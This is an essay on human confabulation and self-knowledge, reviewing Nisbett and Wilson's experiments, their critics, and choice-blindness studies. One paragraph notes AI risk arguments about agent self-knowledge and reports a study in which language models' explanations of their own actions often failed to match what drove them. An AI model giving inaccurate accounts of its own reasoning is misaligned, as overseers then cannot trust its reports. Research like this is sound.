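# Human confabulation and introspective error alongside competent action

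## Action, explanation and four kinds of self-knowledge

A confabulation is a false account that a person gives without meaning to deceive, because they lack the knowledge to give a true one. Clinicians first used the word for the false memories of patients with dementia. Psychologists and philosophers now also use it for the much more common fluent but wrong explanations that healthy people sometimes give for their own choices and judgements, even when the choices are sensible. Research on confabulation draws on experiments with healthy volunteers, studies of patients with brain damage or surgically divided brains, and philosophical work on how people know their own minds.

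*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. A shopper might pick the pair on the far right and, when an interviewer asked why, praise the knit. Position in the row apparently influenced the shoppers' choices, but virtually all of them denied it.

Some process in the shopper settled on the right-hand pair before the interviewer spoke. Another process then produced the remark about the knit. It could draw on what she knows about stockings, what buyers usually care about and what sounds reasonable to a stranger. Neither process checked the remark against whatever made the choice. The shopper could have run a rough check by having someone shuffle the pairs and then choosing again, but few shoppers do this or have much reason to. Choosing and explaining can also go wrong separately.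 For example, a gambler who bets on a horse because of its name, and says so, has explained a bad choice correctly.

People explain some things far more readily than others. In an example Nisbett and Wilson borrow from the psychologist George Miller, people are asked for their mother's maiden name and then how they came up with it. Most can only answer that it just came to them. But people asked why they like a friend or took a job answer at length. If people can observe the process no better in the second case than in the first, their fluent answers must have some other source. *Confabulation and conversation* (2017) traces these answers to a general human "drive for causal understanding" and argues that the same drive is at work in neurological patients. On that view, brain damage gives the patient an abnormal experience, which the patient then explains as anyone would.

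### What counts as confabulation

In the narrow clinical sense, confabulation is a symptom of disorders that impair memory. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a character based on a real patient with frontal brain damage. Henry says correctly that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been 30 years. When asked how he had four children in four months, he says that he adopted them, which is also false. His claim to have been married for four months is a "primary" confabulation, and the adoption story he produces to defend it is a "secondary" one.

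In the broad sense, people can confabulate without being ill. Bortolotti quotes a definition by the psychologists Max Coltheart and Martha Turner. They say people confabulate when they don't know the answer to a question, typically about why they did or believe something, but give one instead of saying "I don't know", with no intention to deceive. Both Henry and the shopper fit this definition.

Researchers disagree about whether a confabulation has to be false. Most of the definitions collected in Bernecker's *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (2017) include falsity, but Bernecker objects that people can confabulate the truth by luck. His example is a hypochondriac who seems to remember, on little or no evidence, having had thyroid cancer, and who did have a cancer that nobody detected. Bortolotti therefore prefers to define confabulation by its poor grounds. Bernecker, whose subject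 is memory, defines it by the lack of a causal link, so that the apparent memory does not depend in the right way on any earlier representation of the event. The objection is fair, but there is a practical reason to keep falsity in the definition, since experimenters can usually catch only the false accounts and a lucky true one looks just like knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying: to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by sending them to a cemetery, where the man they want happens to be hiding. The prisoner has still lied under this definition. The shopper has not, because she believes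 what she says about the knit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal definition in which some motivation or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence to the contrary, and the person's behaviour may suggest some awareness of the truth. One example is a father who explains away every sign of his son's drinking. The shopper has no obvious motive for citing the knit, and she has no evidence about the effect of position to ignore. The boundary between self-deception and confabulation is still blurred, because some confabulated reasons flatter the people who give them.

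An ordinary memory error usually has a real event behind it. In Bernecker's example of "misattribution", a person remembers hearing a piece of trivia from a friend but in fact read it in a newspaper, so they are wrong only about where they came across it. Henry's adoptions have no such event behind them. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, the shopper never knew why she chose, so she can't have forgotten the reason.

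### Introspection and privileged access

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states and processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), nearly all philosophers accept that it must yield judgements about the mind, not the outside world, and that it must concern only one's own mind and only the present or immediate past. Many add that introspection is fairly direct, that it detects a state that already exists, and that it takes a special act of reflection.

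The shopper's judgement that she prefers the right-hand pair could meet every one of these conditions. Her remark about the knit is harder to place because it concerns a cause. Few philosophical accounts treat the causes of attitudes as the main thing that people introspect, so the encyclopedia entry raises the possibility that mistakes about causes are not failures of introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual reading of the stocking study, arguing that researchers mistook the causes of a decision for the decision process itself, and confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back. If this is right, the shopper is still wrong about why she chose, but her mistake is not evidence against introspection proper. The term "causal self-report" means a person's or system's statement of what made it choose or act as it did, and leaves open which faculty produced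 the statement.

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own mind that outside observers do not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) separates two claims often called privileged access: that people know their own minds more securely than they know other things, and that they know them by a method nobody else can use. A person could have the special method without much security. The encyclopedia's entry on introspection illustrates this with a kaleidoscope, an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Only the person holding the kaleidoscope can see its pattern, but that person may count eight sides where there are six, and somebody who knows how the toy works may correct the count without looking.

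Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can know their own attitudes and sensations with "near certainty". They doubted only that people have access to the processes that produce attitudes and behaviour, which is a narrower claim than readers sometimes suppose. In 2002 Wilson narrowed the claim further. He wrote that people do have privileged access to the causes of a response to the extent that the "conscious self" caused it, and that the 1977 argument "was wrong about such cases". How common such cases are is an empirical question.

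### Four kinds of self-knowledge

Philosophers normally use "self-knowledge" for knowledge of one's own mental states. Acting well can call for knowledge of other facts about oneself, and for some information that hardly counts as knowledge in the philosophers' sense. Four kinds are worth keeping apart:

- Causal self-knowledge is knowledge of the factors and processes that produced one's own choice or action. A man who snaps at a colleague and realises that he did so because he skipped lunch has it.
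- Ability self-knowledge is knowledge of what one can do and how likely one is to be right. A cook has it who will happily make dinner for six and turns down a party of forty.
- A control model is a running internal estimate of one's own body or state that guides action. Someone walking downstairs in the dark relies on one to place each foot, and need not be able to report anything about it.
- Situational self-knowledge is knowledge of what one is, where one is placed, what one is trying to do and who can intervene. A trainee on a first day at a shop till knows that she is a trainee, which till is hers, that she is there to serve customers, and that the manager can cancel a sale.

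A person can have plenty of one kind of self-knowledge and little of another. A tennis player may know to within a few points how often her second serve goes in and have no idea why it fails. Control models in particular can be excellent even when the person can't describe them. The encyclopedia's entry on introspection notes that parts of the brain may monitor other parts constantly and without effort, and that philosophers do not generally call this introspection. The shopper walked to the counter, knew that she could tell good stockings from bad ones, and knew that she was talking to an interviewer. She lacked only knowledge of what caused her preference, and this gap did her no harm that day, whereas an equally bad control model would have caused her trouble on the stairs.

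These distinctions matter for AI because, according to some arguments about the risks of advanced AI, a capable agent would need to understand itself. Human beings look like a counterexample, since they often act well and misdescribe why, but whether they are one depends on which kind of self-knowledge the agent would need. An agent that knew what it could do and who could stop it might get by with a poor theory of its own motives. Language models have shown a similar gap between action and explanation. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested them on two engineering tasks. In compiler optimisation, where the models could observe little of what determined the result, their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In hyperparameter tuning, which means choosing the settings that govern how a model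 trains, they could observe more, and their explanations were right more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. Two tasks are limited evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap between them runs from 33 to 91 points.

### How to show that a causal self-report is wrong

Researchers cannot directly observe what caused the shopper's choice, so they study it indirectly. They vary one factor between otherwise similar groups, measure whether behaviour changes with it, and then ask people what influenced them. If the factor changed behaviour and people deny that it mattered, some of the denials are false. Claims that the factor mattered are also doubtful when it had no effect on behaviour.

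Nisbett and Wilson ran tests of both sorts. In one, 152 students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The students' average ratings of emotional impact differed between the two versions by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it increased the impact.

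In another test, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. The pair "ocean-moon" was meant to make "Tide" a more likely answer. Across eight such cues, the average share of students giving the target word doubled from 10% to 20%. Almost none mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

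The detergent test also exposes a limit of the method, which is that it measures an effect on a group. Take 100 students who have seen a cue, at the average rates. Twenty give the target word, and about ten of them would have given it anyway. Nobody can tell which ten, so the student who says that her mother uses Tide may well be right. Nisbett and Wilson dealt with this by calculating an "awareness ratio" for each word:

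awareness ratio = students who report an influence ÷ (cued students who give the word − uncued students who give it)

The denominator estimates how many students the cue influenced. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. A ratio of 0 meant that the whole group had missed a real influence. When the ratio was well above 100%, some students were probably claiming the cue had influenced them when it had not. A ratio of exactly 100% would have proved little, because the students who reported an influence might not have been the ones who were influenced.

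Bortolotti illustrates the difficulty of interpreting people's explanations with three imagined shoppers, who all say they chose the right-hand stockings because they were the brightest. Sylvia did choose them because she thought they were the brightest, so her explanation is accurate although her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose them because of their position, and he confabulates. Swati also chose them because of their position, but she takes "why?" as a request to justify the choice, and gives a good reason for buying the stockings without claiming that she acted on it. Bortolotti thinks Roberto is the most plausible model of the real participants. Researchers can partly distinguish the three by asking directly whether position had any effect, as Nisbett and Wilson did, because that question is hard to mistake for a request for justification. But it will not distinguish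 Sylvia from Roberto if position made the stockings look brightest to her. She would then be right about her reason but wrong to deny that position had an effect.

A correct report need not come from introspection. A woman who says a bad night made her short-tempered is probably right, and so is the colleague who heard about the night and says the same. Nisbett and Wilson hold that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what, and that their answers are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. The Updike test fits this account. Students who had not seen the deleted passages predicted what effect the passages would have had, and their predictions came very close to the effects that actual readers reported, though both groups were wrong.

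That result suggests a test of privileged access, the observer comparison, in which researchers check whether people explain their own choices better than informed outsiders do. If they do no better, their reports can be explained without a private source. If they do better, introspection is only one possible reason, because people also know more than strangers about their own habits and history. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, recount how research along these lines stalled in the 1980s. The psychologist Peter White reviewed it, found the tests inconclusive and warned against assuming any straightforward relationship between introspective access and accurate reports. Johansson and his colleagues add a difficulty specific to healthy people. With a patient like Henry, a researcher can check the answer against the facts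 of his life. But nobody had established what a genuine introspective report of ordinary reasons for ordinary choices looks like, so researchers had nothing to compare a suspect report with.

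## Explaining a choice by guessing its likely cause

Suppose a friend asks a man why he enjoyed a party, and he says he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that he learned this by looking inward. They think he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, decided sensibly that they do when they like the company, and checked his memory only to make sure that his worst enemies weren't there. His only advantage over an outsider is that he can make this check.

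In Nisbett and Wilson's account, a person may be well aware of both their response and the thing that influenced it, such as the end of the row in the stocking study, but does not observe the effect of one on the other. When asked why they responded as they did, the person looks for a cause that seems likely to produce such a response and reports the best candidate. This may feel like introspection, but Nisbett and Wilson think it is only a judgement of plausibility. They compare it with "representativeness", a shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in people's judgements of probability. People decide whether a man is likely to be a librarian by how well he fits their picture of librarians, and ignore how many librarians there are. Similarly, a good knit, unlike a place on a table, fits most people's picture of a reason for liking stockings.

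The theories behind these judgements come from several sources. Some are explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light changed. Others are unstated beliefs that people absorb from their culture, such as that flowers please the person who gets them. Still others come from personal observation, as when a golfer notices that he is grouchy whenever he fails to break 100. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that such observations count for less than people think, because the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman had shown that people overlook strong correlations they have no reason to expect and see expected ones that aren't there. If no existing theory fits, a person can make one up from associations between the supposed cause and the response.

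People also arrive at correct explanations by guessing a likely cause. If a stranger hits a man, the man will correctly say that he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, but anybody could have given that answer for him. Nisbett and Wilson expect errors when other causes also seem plausible. They also expect errors when the real cause is the order in which people saw things, something that didn't happen (such as a greeting), or something small that had a large effect. Insomniacs in one of Nisbett's earlier studies blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked smaller possible causes, such as an overheated room or a cigarette just before bed.

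People who explain their choices this way don't feel that they are guessing. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that they are misled by the private knowledge they do have. A woman who knows what she is attending to, feeling and planning can easily suppose that she also knows how her mind reached its verdict. People also mistake an intermediate step for the whole process. An acquaintance of the two psychologists said he knew exactly how he had recalled his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But this doesn't explain how he thought of his uncle's surname. Everyday life seldom corrects such theories. An insomniac who blames stress, but sleeps soundly in the most stressful week of his life, can decide that he must have been tired enough that week to sleep despite the stress.

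### Influences that people missed

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords lay about the room, and people soon found easy solutions, such as lengthening one of the cords. Each time, Maier told them to find another. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, and most people could not find it on their own. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging as he wandered around the room. The person was typically tying on a weight within 45 seconds.

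Maier then asked people how they had come up with the idea. One answer was "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third of the people mentioned the moving cord, and only after persistent questioning. Maier had also tried a decoy, twirling a weight on a cord, and had established that it did not help anyone solve the problem. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint said the decoy had helped and denied that the real hint had played any part.

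Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even the people who correctly credited the hint may have been guessing, since they might have named it only because it seemed the most likely cause. The decoy result shows that people can credit a more plausible candidate instead of the real cause, but it doesn't show what people relied on when they had seen no decoy. Maier also used a single spatial problem, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

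In a 1966 experiment on pain, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter also found that most people did not report a likely cause of their behaviour. They asked people to take a series of electric shocks of increasing strength. Some first swallowed a placebo and were told that it would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Electric shocks commonly produce the same symptoms, and the experimenters expected people who could blame the pill for them to tolerate stronger shocks. As expected, these people took four times as much current as people who had only the shocks to blame. In interviews afterwards, a typical explanation was that the person had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, people typically found it very interesting and thought that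 many others would reason that way, but said that they had not.

Those three people can hardly account for the whole difference. If the other nine had taken no more current than the comparison group, each of the three would have needed to take about 13 times as much to raise the average fourfold. A better objection is that the experimenters never observed people's reasoning about the pill and only guessed at it. Nisbett and Wilson reply that it doesn't matter much whether the guess is right, because something about the pill and its description changed how much current people took, and the participants' explanations left it out.

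The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley encountered the same denials in their studies of bystanders. People who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room were less likely to go and help the more people overheard it. Latané and Darley asked their subjects about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and the subjects kept saying that other people's presence had not influenced them. These subjects had a motive for denial, because it is embarrassing to admit leaving someone in distress for such a trivial reason.

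Nisbett and Wilson designed their own experiments partly to avoid such problems. They chose everyday judgements in which people had little stake, and they used little deception. They also made sure that people knew about both the possible influence and their own response. In the word-pair study, nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, including "ocean-moon", so forgetting does not explain why they almost never mentioned them. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect. But their reports of which pairs had affected them had a slightly negative correlation with the pairs' actual effects. Outsiders who had only read about the study guessed which pairs would work. Their guesses tended to agree with the students' reports, and also had a slightly negative correlation with the actual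 effects.

Nisbett and Wilson found the stocking result by accident, while trying to influence people's judgements through the smell of the garments. The smell had no effect, but they noticed that position did. The effect appeared among 378 passers-by who judged four different nightgowns and 52 who judged identical stockings. People preferred the right-most pair of stockings to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position unprompted, and when the interviewer asked about it, people usually gave a worried glance, as though they had misheard or were talking to a madman.

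In another experiment, students got cause and effect the wrong way round. They watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him answer warmly and enthusiastically, and half saw him come across as rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found all three attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The teacher's manner had therefore affected how they rated these features. Yet students who saw the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, and denied that disliking him had affected their ratings. Their explanation sounds more plausible because people ordinarily give an irritating accent as a reason for disliking someone, while dislike seems a poor reason for finding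 an accent irritating.

### Influences that people imagined

People also attributed their reactions to factors that made no difference, as the readers of *Rabbit, Run* did with the passage about the crib. In one test, 90 students watched a short documentary. Some heard a power saw running in the hall, and others saw the film out of focus. Neither distraction had a detectable effect on how they rated the film. But 55% of the students who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings, and 27% of those who saw the blurred film said the same about the focus.

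In a further test, 75 students predicted how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. Some read a description assuring them that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The assurance did not change the predictions, but most students who read it said it had affected theirs, and more than 80% of those said it had made them willing to take more. In another test, 60 students estimated how people at their university had behaved on average in three experiments. Some had first learned how one particular person behaved. That one case influenced their estimates anywhere from a great deal to not at all, but they reported relying on it moderately every time.

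Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their own data do not hold up when analysed for "demand characteristics", the cues from which subjects work out what an experimenter wants to hear. The film study is clearly open to this objection, because the experimenter apologised for the poor viewing conditions and then asked whether they had affected the ratings, which practically invites a yes. Nisbett and Wilson concede that such pressure could have contributed to the results, and that people in the stocking study may instead have denied an effect of position to avoid looking foolish. But the apology can't fully explain the film results, since the students with the blurred picture heard it too and were only half as likely to report an effect.

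Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose their experimental situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about why they acted as they did. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often people are wrong in ordinary life. But the selection is less of a problem than it sounds, because the two psychologists were bad at predicting what would influence their subjects. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, many that they expected to have no effect did have one, and their predictions were generally no more accurate than the subjects' reports. This also fits their theory rather well, since they reasoned from plausibility and made the same sort of mistakes as their subjects.

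Wilson and Nisbett (1978) published a fuller report of four such experiments and concluded that research relying on people's accounts of what influenced them may be a poor guide to the real influences. That conclusion is well supported for survey and market researchers, who mostly want to know about groups, but it is harder to tell whether a particular person's account is wrong.

### What a group result shows about one person

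In the word-pair study, about half of the cued students' target answers would have come anyway. The same arithmetic works for any cue:

share of responses due to the cue = (rate with the cue − rate without it) ÷ rate with the cue

For the word pairs, the formula gives (20 − 10) ÷ 20, or one half. It assumes that the cue never led anyone away from the target answer. If "ocean-moon" also led a few students away from Tide, the pair must have produced more than half of the Tide answers to reach the same total.

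The share was probably much higher in Maier's experiment, the oldest of these. People had been stuck for minutes, most of them would not have found the pendulum unaided, and they typically found it within 45 seconds of seeing the cord move. The rate without the hint must have been low for so short a period, so the share due to the hint was close to one, and almost anyone who denied its help was mistaken. This makes Maier's experiment the strongest evidence of individual error. The stocking experiment, the most famous of these, is the weakest evidence because its share was lowest. With four identical pairs and no effect of position, about 25% of shoppers would still have chosen the right-hand pair. In Wilson and Nisbett's fuller report 40% chose it, so the share due to position was (40 − 25) ÷ 40, or about 0.38.

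A factor can also affect individuals even if it has no average effect. The power saw might have lowered some students' ratings of the film by irritating them and raised others' by making them concentrate. Some of the students who complained about the noise would then have been right about its effect on them.

Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that a cue may be necessary for a response without being sufficient. For example, a student might need both the word pair and her mother's laundry to think of Tide. If she explains her answer by saying that her mother uses Tide, she names one real cause and leaves out the other. Her report would be false only if she also denied that the word pair mattered.

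The best-known early reply, Smith and Miller's *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983) explains that Smith and Miller and other critics also attacked the design. Each subject met only one version of the situation, such as a warm teacher or a cold one, or a story with or without the crib. The experimenters could detect an effect only by comparing groups, so it seems unreasonable to expect a subject in one group to detect it.

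Nisbett and Lee Ross answered in 1980 that people in everyday life also see only one version of a situation. A student knows one warm teacher or one cold teacher, never two copies of the same man who differ only in warmth. In their words, "life itself has a between design". This is a good defence of the experiments as a model of everyday explanation, but a much weaker defence of the claim that people are bad at observing their own thoughts. If a person can find out what influenced her only by comparing her own case with others she has not seen, her failure to find out does not show that she is bad at introspection.

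### Comparing subjects with observers

Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people will explain their own judgements no better than outsiders do. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in 1977 by giving women a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied whether the file made clear that she was physically attractive, that she had superb academic credentials, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and that she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether readers were told they would meet her or someone else. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how each of the five facts had influenced each judgement. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that a person was attractive would influence how much they liked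 her.

The readers' reports, averaged over the group, correlated as follows with the observers' average predictions and with the facts' real effects:

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Nisbett and Bellows had predicted that readers would do best on intelligence, because the culture has clear ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent and much vaguer ones about what makes someone seem flexible. But the observers matched the readers on intelligence too, with a correlation of 0.98 between their predictions and the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson call this the strongest possible support for their view and propose a stricter definition of awareness, under which a correct report shows awareness of an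 influence only if it is more accurate than what an observer could report from a general description.

Each correlation is uncertain because it is calculated from only five points, one for each fact. By the usual approximation, a correlation of −0.31 across five points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.94 to 0.79. That is far too wide to establish that the readers' accuracy on liking was "literally nil", as Nisbett and Wilson put it. The agreement between readers and observers is more convincing because it was high for all four judgements.

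Averaging can also hide accurate individual reports. Suppose the spilled coffee made half of the readers like the applicant more and half like her less by the same amount, and each reader correctly reported the effect on her own rating. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so the averages would not show that every reader was right. Smith and Miller therefore compared each reader's report with her own ratings in the original data. According to MacCoun, they found small but significant correlations, with readers who called a fact influential tending to give above-average ratings when that fact was present. Smith and Miller took this as clear evidence that people have access to their own mental processes.

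Individual reports appear to carry some information that the group averages concealed, but it is less clear whether that information came from introspection. A reader who noticed that she had given the applicant a very high mark for likeability could have reasoned that the applicant's good looks must have helped. She would then have been applying a theory to her own visible answer, as an outsider who knew the mark could also have done. Nisbett and Ross raised this worry about experiments that show the same person many versions of a case, where people have plenty of chances to watch their own behaviour.

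Researchers ran several such experiments in the early 1980s and reached different conclusions. In one, described by MacCoun, Peter White asked people how much they liked each of a series of fictitious characters and what had influenced their judgements. People who explained each judgement immediately were more accurate about the influence of some traits than people who did so a week later. White inferred that memory of the process had helped. But Sprangers and colleagues (1987), in *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson*, reanalysed his data and found no evidence of this. MacCoun ran a similar test with 32 descriptions of people, telling some students to think aloud and others to pay close attention. The students' reports were significantly accurate, but neither the instructions nor a week's delay made a significant difference.

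In an experiment by Peter Wright and Peter Rip, 140 high-school students and their parents ranked 32 imaginary colleges, then estimated how much each feature of the colleges had influenced their own rankings and those of the rest of their family. People were more accurate about themselves than their relatives were about them, although the relatives knew them well and had just done the same task. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, include this among the results that clearly show that people have an advantage over observers in explaining their own choices. By contrast, the psychologists Weiss and Brown had women record their moods every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. The women's later ratings of these influences differed greatly from the weights that Weiss and Brown calculated from the diaries,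 and outsiders gave almost the same ratings as the women. Timothy Wilson and two colleagues got a similar result when they asked people what predicted their moods instead of what caused them.

One possibly important difference between the two sets of results is that a person ranking colleges has the relevant features in front of her and weighs them deliberately, whereas people don't decide on their moods. More recent comparisons with observers have focused on deliberate choices like ranking colleges.

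Equal accuracy between subjects and observers proves less than Nisbett and Wilson's definition of awareness suggests, because the two groups may have reached the same answer by different routes. Someone who goes indoors because it is raining may know her reason directly, and a neighbour who sees her run for the door will guess the same reason. Adair and Spinner call the comparison confounded. It is still simpler to explain the reports by a shared theory alone. This argument is strongest where subjects and observers make the same mistakes, as they did about liking and flexibility, because subjects with a private view of the facts should have given different answers from observers.

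### What introspection could have revealed

Several critics say the experiments asked people about the wrong thing. Newell and Shanks develop an argument about the stockings that they credit to Smith and Miller. Shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right. Suppose a shopper compared each pair with the one before it and preferred the later pair unless it was worse. Because the pairs were identical, this rule would lead her to choose the rightmost one. She would have been judging quality, and position would have mattered only by setting the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her with someone who sees one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and chooses Thursday's. It would be odd to say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

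Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a similar explanation, that shoppers carried over a habit of holding off on the first garments they saw in favour of later ones. If that is right, a shopper could truthfully deny that the right-hand side of the table had attracted her. She would still have been wrong to give the knit as her reason, because every pair had the same knit and she chose out of a preference for the later one. Nobody knows whether the shoppers could have reported that preference, since Nisbett and Wilson did not ask about it. Newell and Shanks also argue that psychologists have greatly exaggerated unconscious influences on decisions in general. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness weaken much of the evidence, but think that Newell and Shanks understate what remains.

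In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review, a philosopher objects to the stocking study on different grounds. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. The philosopher calls these "degraded conditions" and compares the experiment to testing colour vision in dim light. People might introspect their reasons very well when they have them, and fall back on theories only when they find none. This is a fair criticism of the stocking study, and Johansson and colleagues also wish that Nisbett and Wilson had used real products of varying quality. But it doesn't apply to the students who watched the teacher. His coldness was a good reason to dislike him, and they still misjudged how that dislike had affected their view of his accent. The philosopher also admits that a better test would be hard to design, because the experimenter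 would need to know for certain what the person's reason was.

The December 2025 article *Telling Just What We Know* makes the complaint in its most general form by separating the process of deciding from its causes. A man choosing between two flats may be able to report that he is weighing the rent against the journey to work, but have no idea why he minds the journey so much. On this view, his ignorance of the cause does not reduce his knowledge of the weighing. Nisbett and Wilson, by contrast, used "process" to mean whatever connects a stimulus to a response, so in their terms somebody who misses the connection has missed the process.

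Maier's experiment is a useful test of the disagreement because he asked people to describe the experience of getting the idea, and most could say only that it had come to them. They seem to have been unaware of the process as well as its cause. But they were answering after the event, and the article does not count looking back as introspection. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this reply, saying that their studies do not show that people could never be accurate, and that experimenters might get more accurate reports by interrupting a process while it was happening or by training people to attend to it. They thought such procedures would have theoretical interest but little bearing on ordinary life, where people are usually asked why after they have acted.

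Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined "process" and had stated their position in a way that no result could refute. As MacCoun reports the objection, Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between the contents of the mind and its processes lets a defender of the theory call whatever a person reports correctly "content" and whatever the person gets wrong "process". White added that any process can be divided into smaller ones, so there will always be some step that a person has failed to describe.

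Part of the theory escapes this criticism. Nisbett and Bellows predicted which judgement people would explain accurately, and used observers to measure plausibility independently of whether the subjects were right. The claim that people rely heavily on shared theories can therefore be tested, and it did well. The claim that people have no direct access to their mental processes is much harder to test. Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person may sometimes explain her behaviour more accurately than an observer because she knows her own intentions, her history, or what she was paying attention to. They count this knowledge as content, not process, so they could keep their claim about process even if subjects clearly outperformed observers.

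White came to think that the research had reached a dead end. In a 1987 passage that Johansson and colleagues quote, he called the original proposal untestable "at present" and said it had shrunk to the simpler hypothesis that knowing about the mental activity between stimulus and response does not make people's causal reports significantly more accurate. He expected little from further refinement of the tests, and his review a year later described the field's confusion at length. Johansson and colleagues were more hopeful. They pointed out that the earlier method demanded a lot of experimenters, who had to influence people's decisions in secret. They instead proposed letting people choose freely, covertly handing them the option they had rejected, and asking why they had picked it. The experimenter then knows in each case that the person is explaining a choice they did not make.

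## Giving reasons for a choice that was switched

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced this method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, which reports an experiment on facial attractiveness at Lund University in Sweden. On most switched trials, participants accepted a picture they had just rejected and explained why they preferred it. The researchers called this choice blindness, a name that suggests people don't notice the switch. Experimenters can only observe that people don't report it, so choice blindness is best defined as a person's failure to report that the option presented as their choice is the one they rejected. Noticing a switch without saying so is called covert detection, and researchers disagree about how common it is.

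### A switched trial

The experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces and asks the participant which face she finds more attractive. He has hidden a copy of each photograph behind the other. She points to the face on the left. He lays the cards face down, slides the card hidden behind the left-hand photograph across the table, and covers the photograph itself with his sleeve. About two seconds later she picks up the card, sees the woman she rejected, and has to say straight away why she chose this face.

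Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs of faces. The experimenter switched the faces in the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, and asked for reasons for those three choices and three others. Two participants saw through the trick because he performed it badly, which left 118 people and 354 switches. Participants showed some sign of noticing 46 of these (13%) at the time. Depending on their group, they had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. Those with unlimited time noticed more, but they caught no more than 27% of the switches at the time, even when the two faces were clearly different.

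Afterwards Johansson and colleagues asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd. They then described an experiment in which someone secretly switches the faces, and 84% of the participants who had noticed nothing said they would notice such a switch. Finally they revealed the trick and let anyone who then claimed to have noticed it pick out the suspicious pictures. By all these measures together, participants detected no more than 26% of the switches. Even this figure overstates how often an unsuspecting person notices, because someone who catches one switch starts watching for others.

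### Comparing the reasons

When people explained a choice they had not made, their explanations were much like those they gave for their real choices. Raters who did not know which trials were switched compared the two and found no difference in how often people had no reason to give, how much they laughed, how long their answers were or which tense they used. The answers were also equally emotional, detailed and confident. People questioned their own motives more often on switched trials, but only in 5% of their answers.

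Many such answers, like "She has a nice face," could apply to either woman, so they can't be checked against the choice. Johansson and colleagues looked for answers that mentioned a feature only one of the two faces had, and counted an answer only if all the raters agreed. Some answers fitted only the new face. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde woman might say that he chose her for her dark hair. The dark hair can't have been his reason, so the experimenter knows, unlike in the stocking study, that a particular individual's causal self-report is false.

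Other answers fitted only the original face. In one example, a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman says that he chose her because she smiled. Johansson and colleagues count this as truthful, but it shows only that he was still drawing on his original choice. The smile may not have been what attracted him. The shopper who praised the knit was also talking about the stockings she had really chosen.

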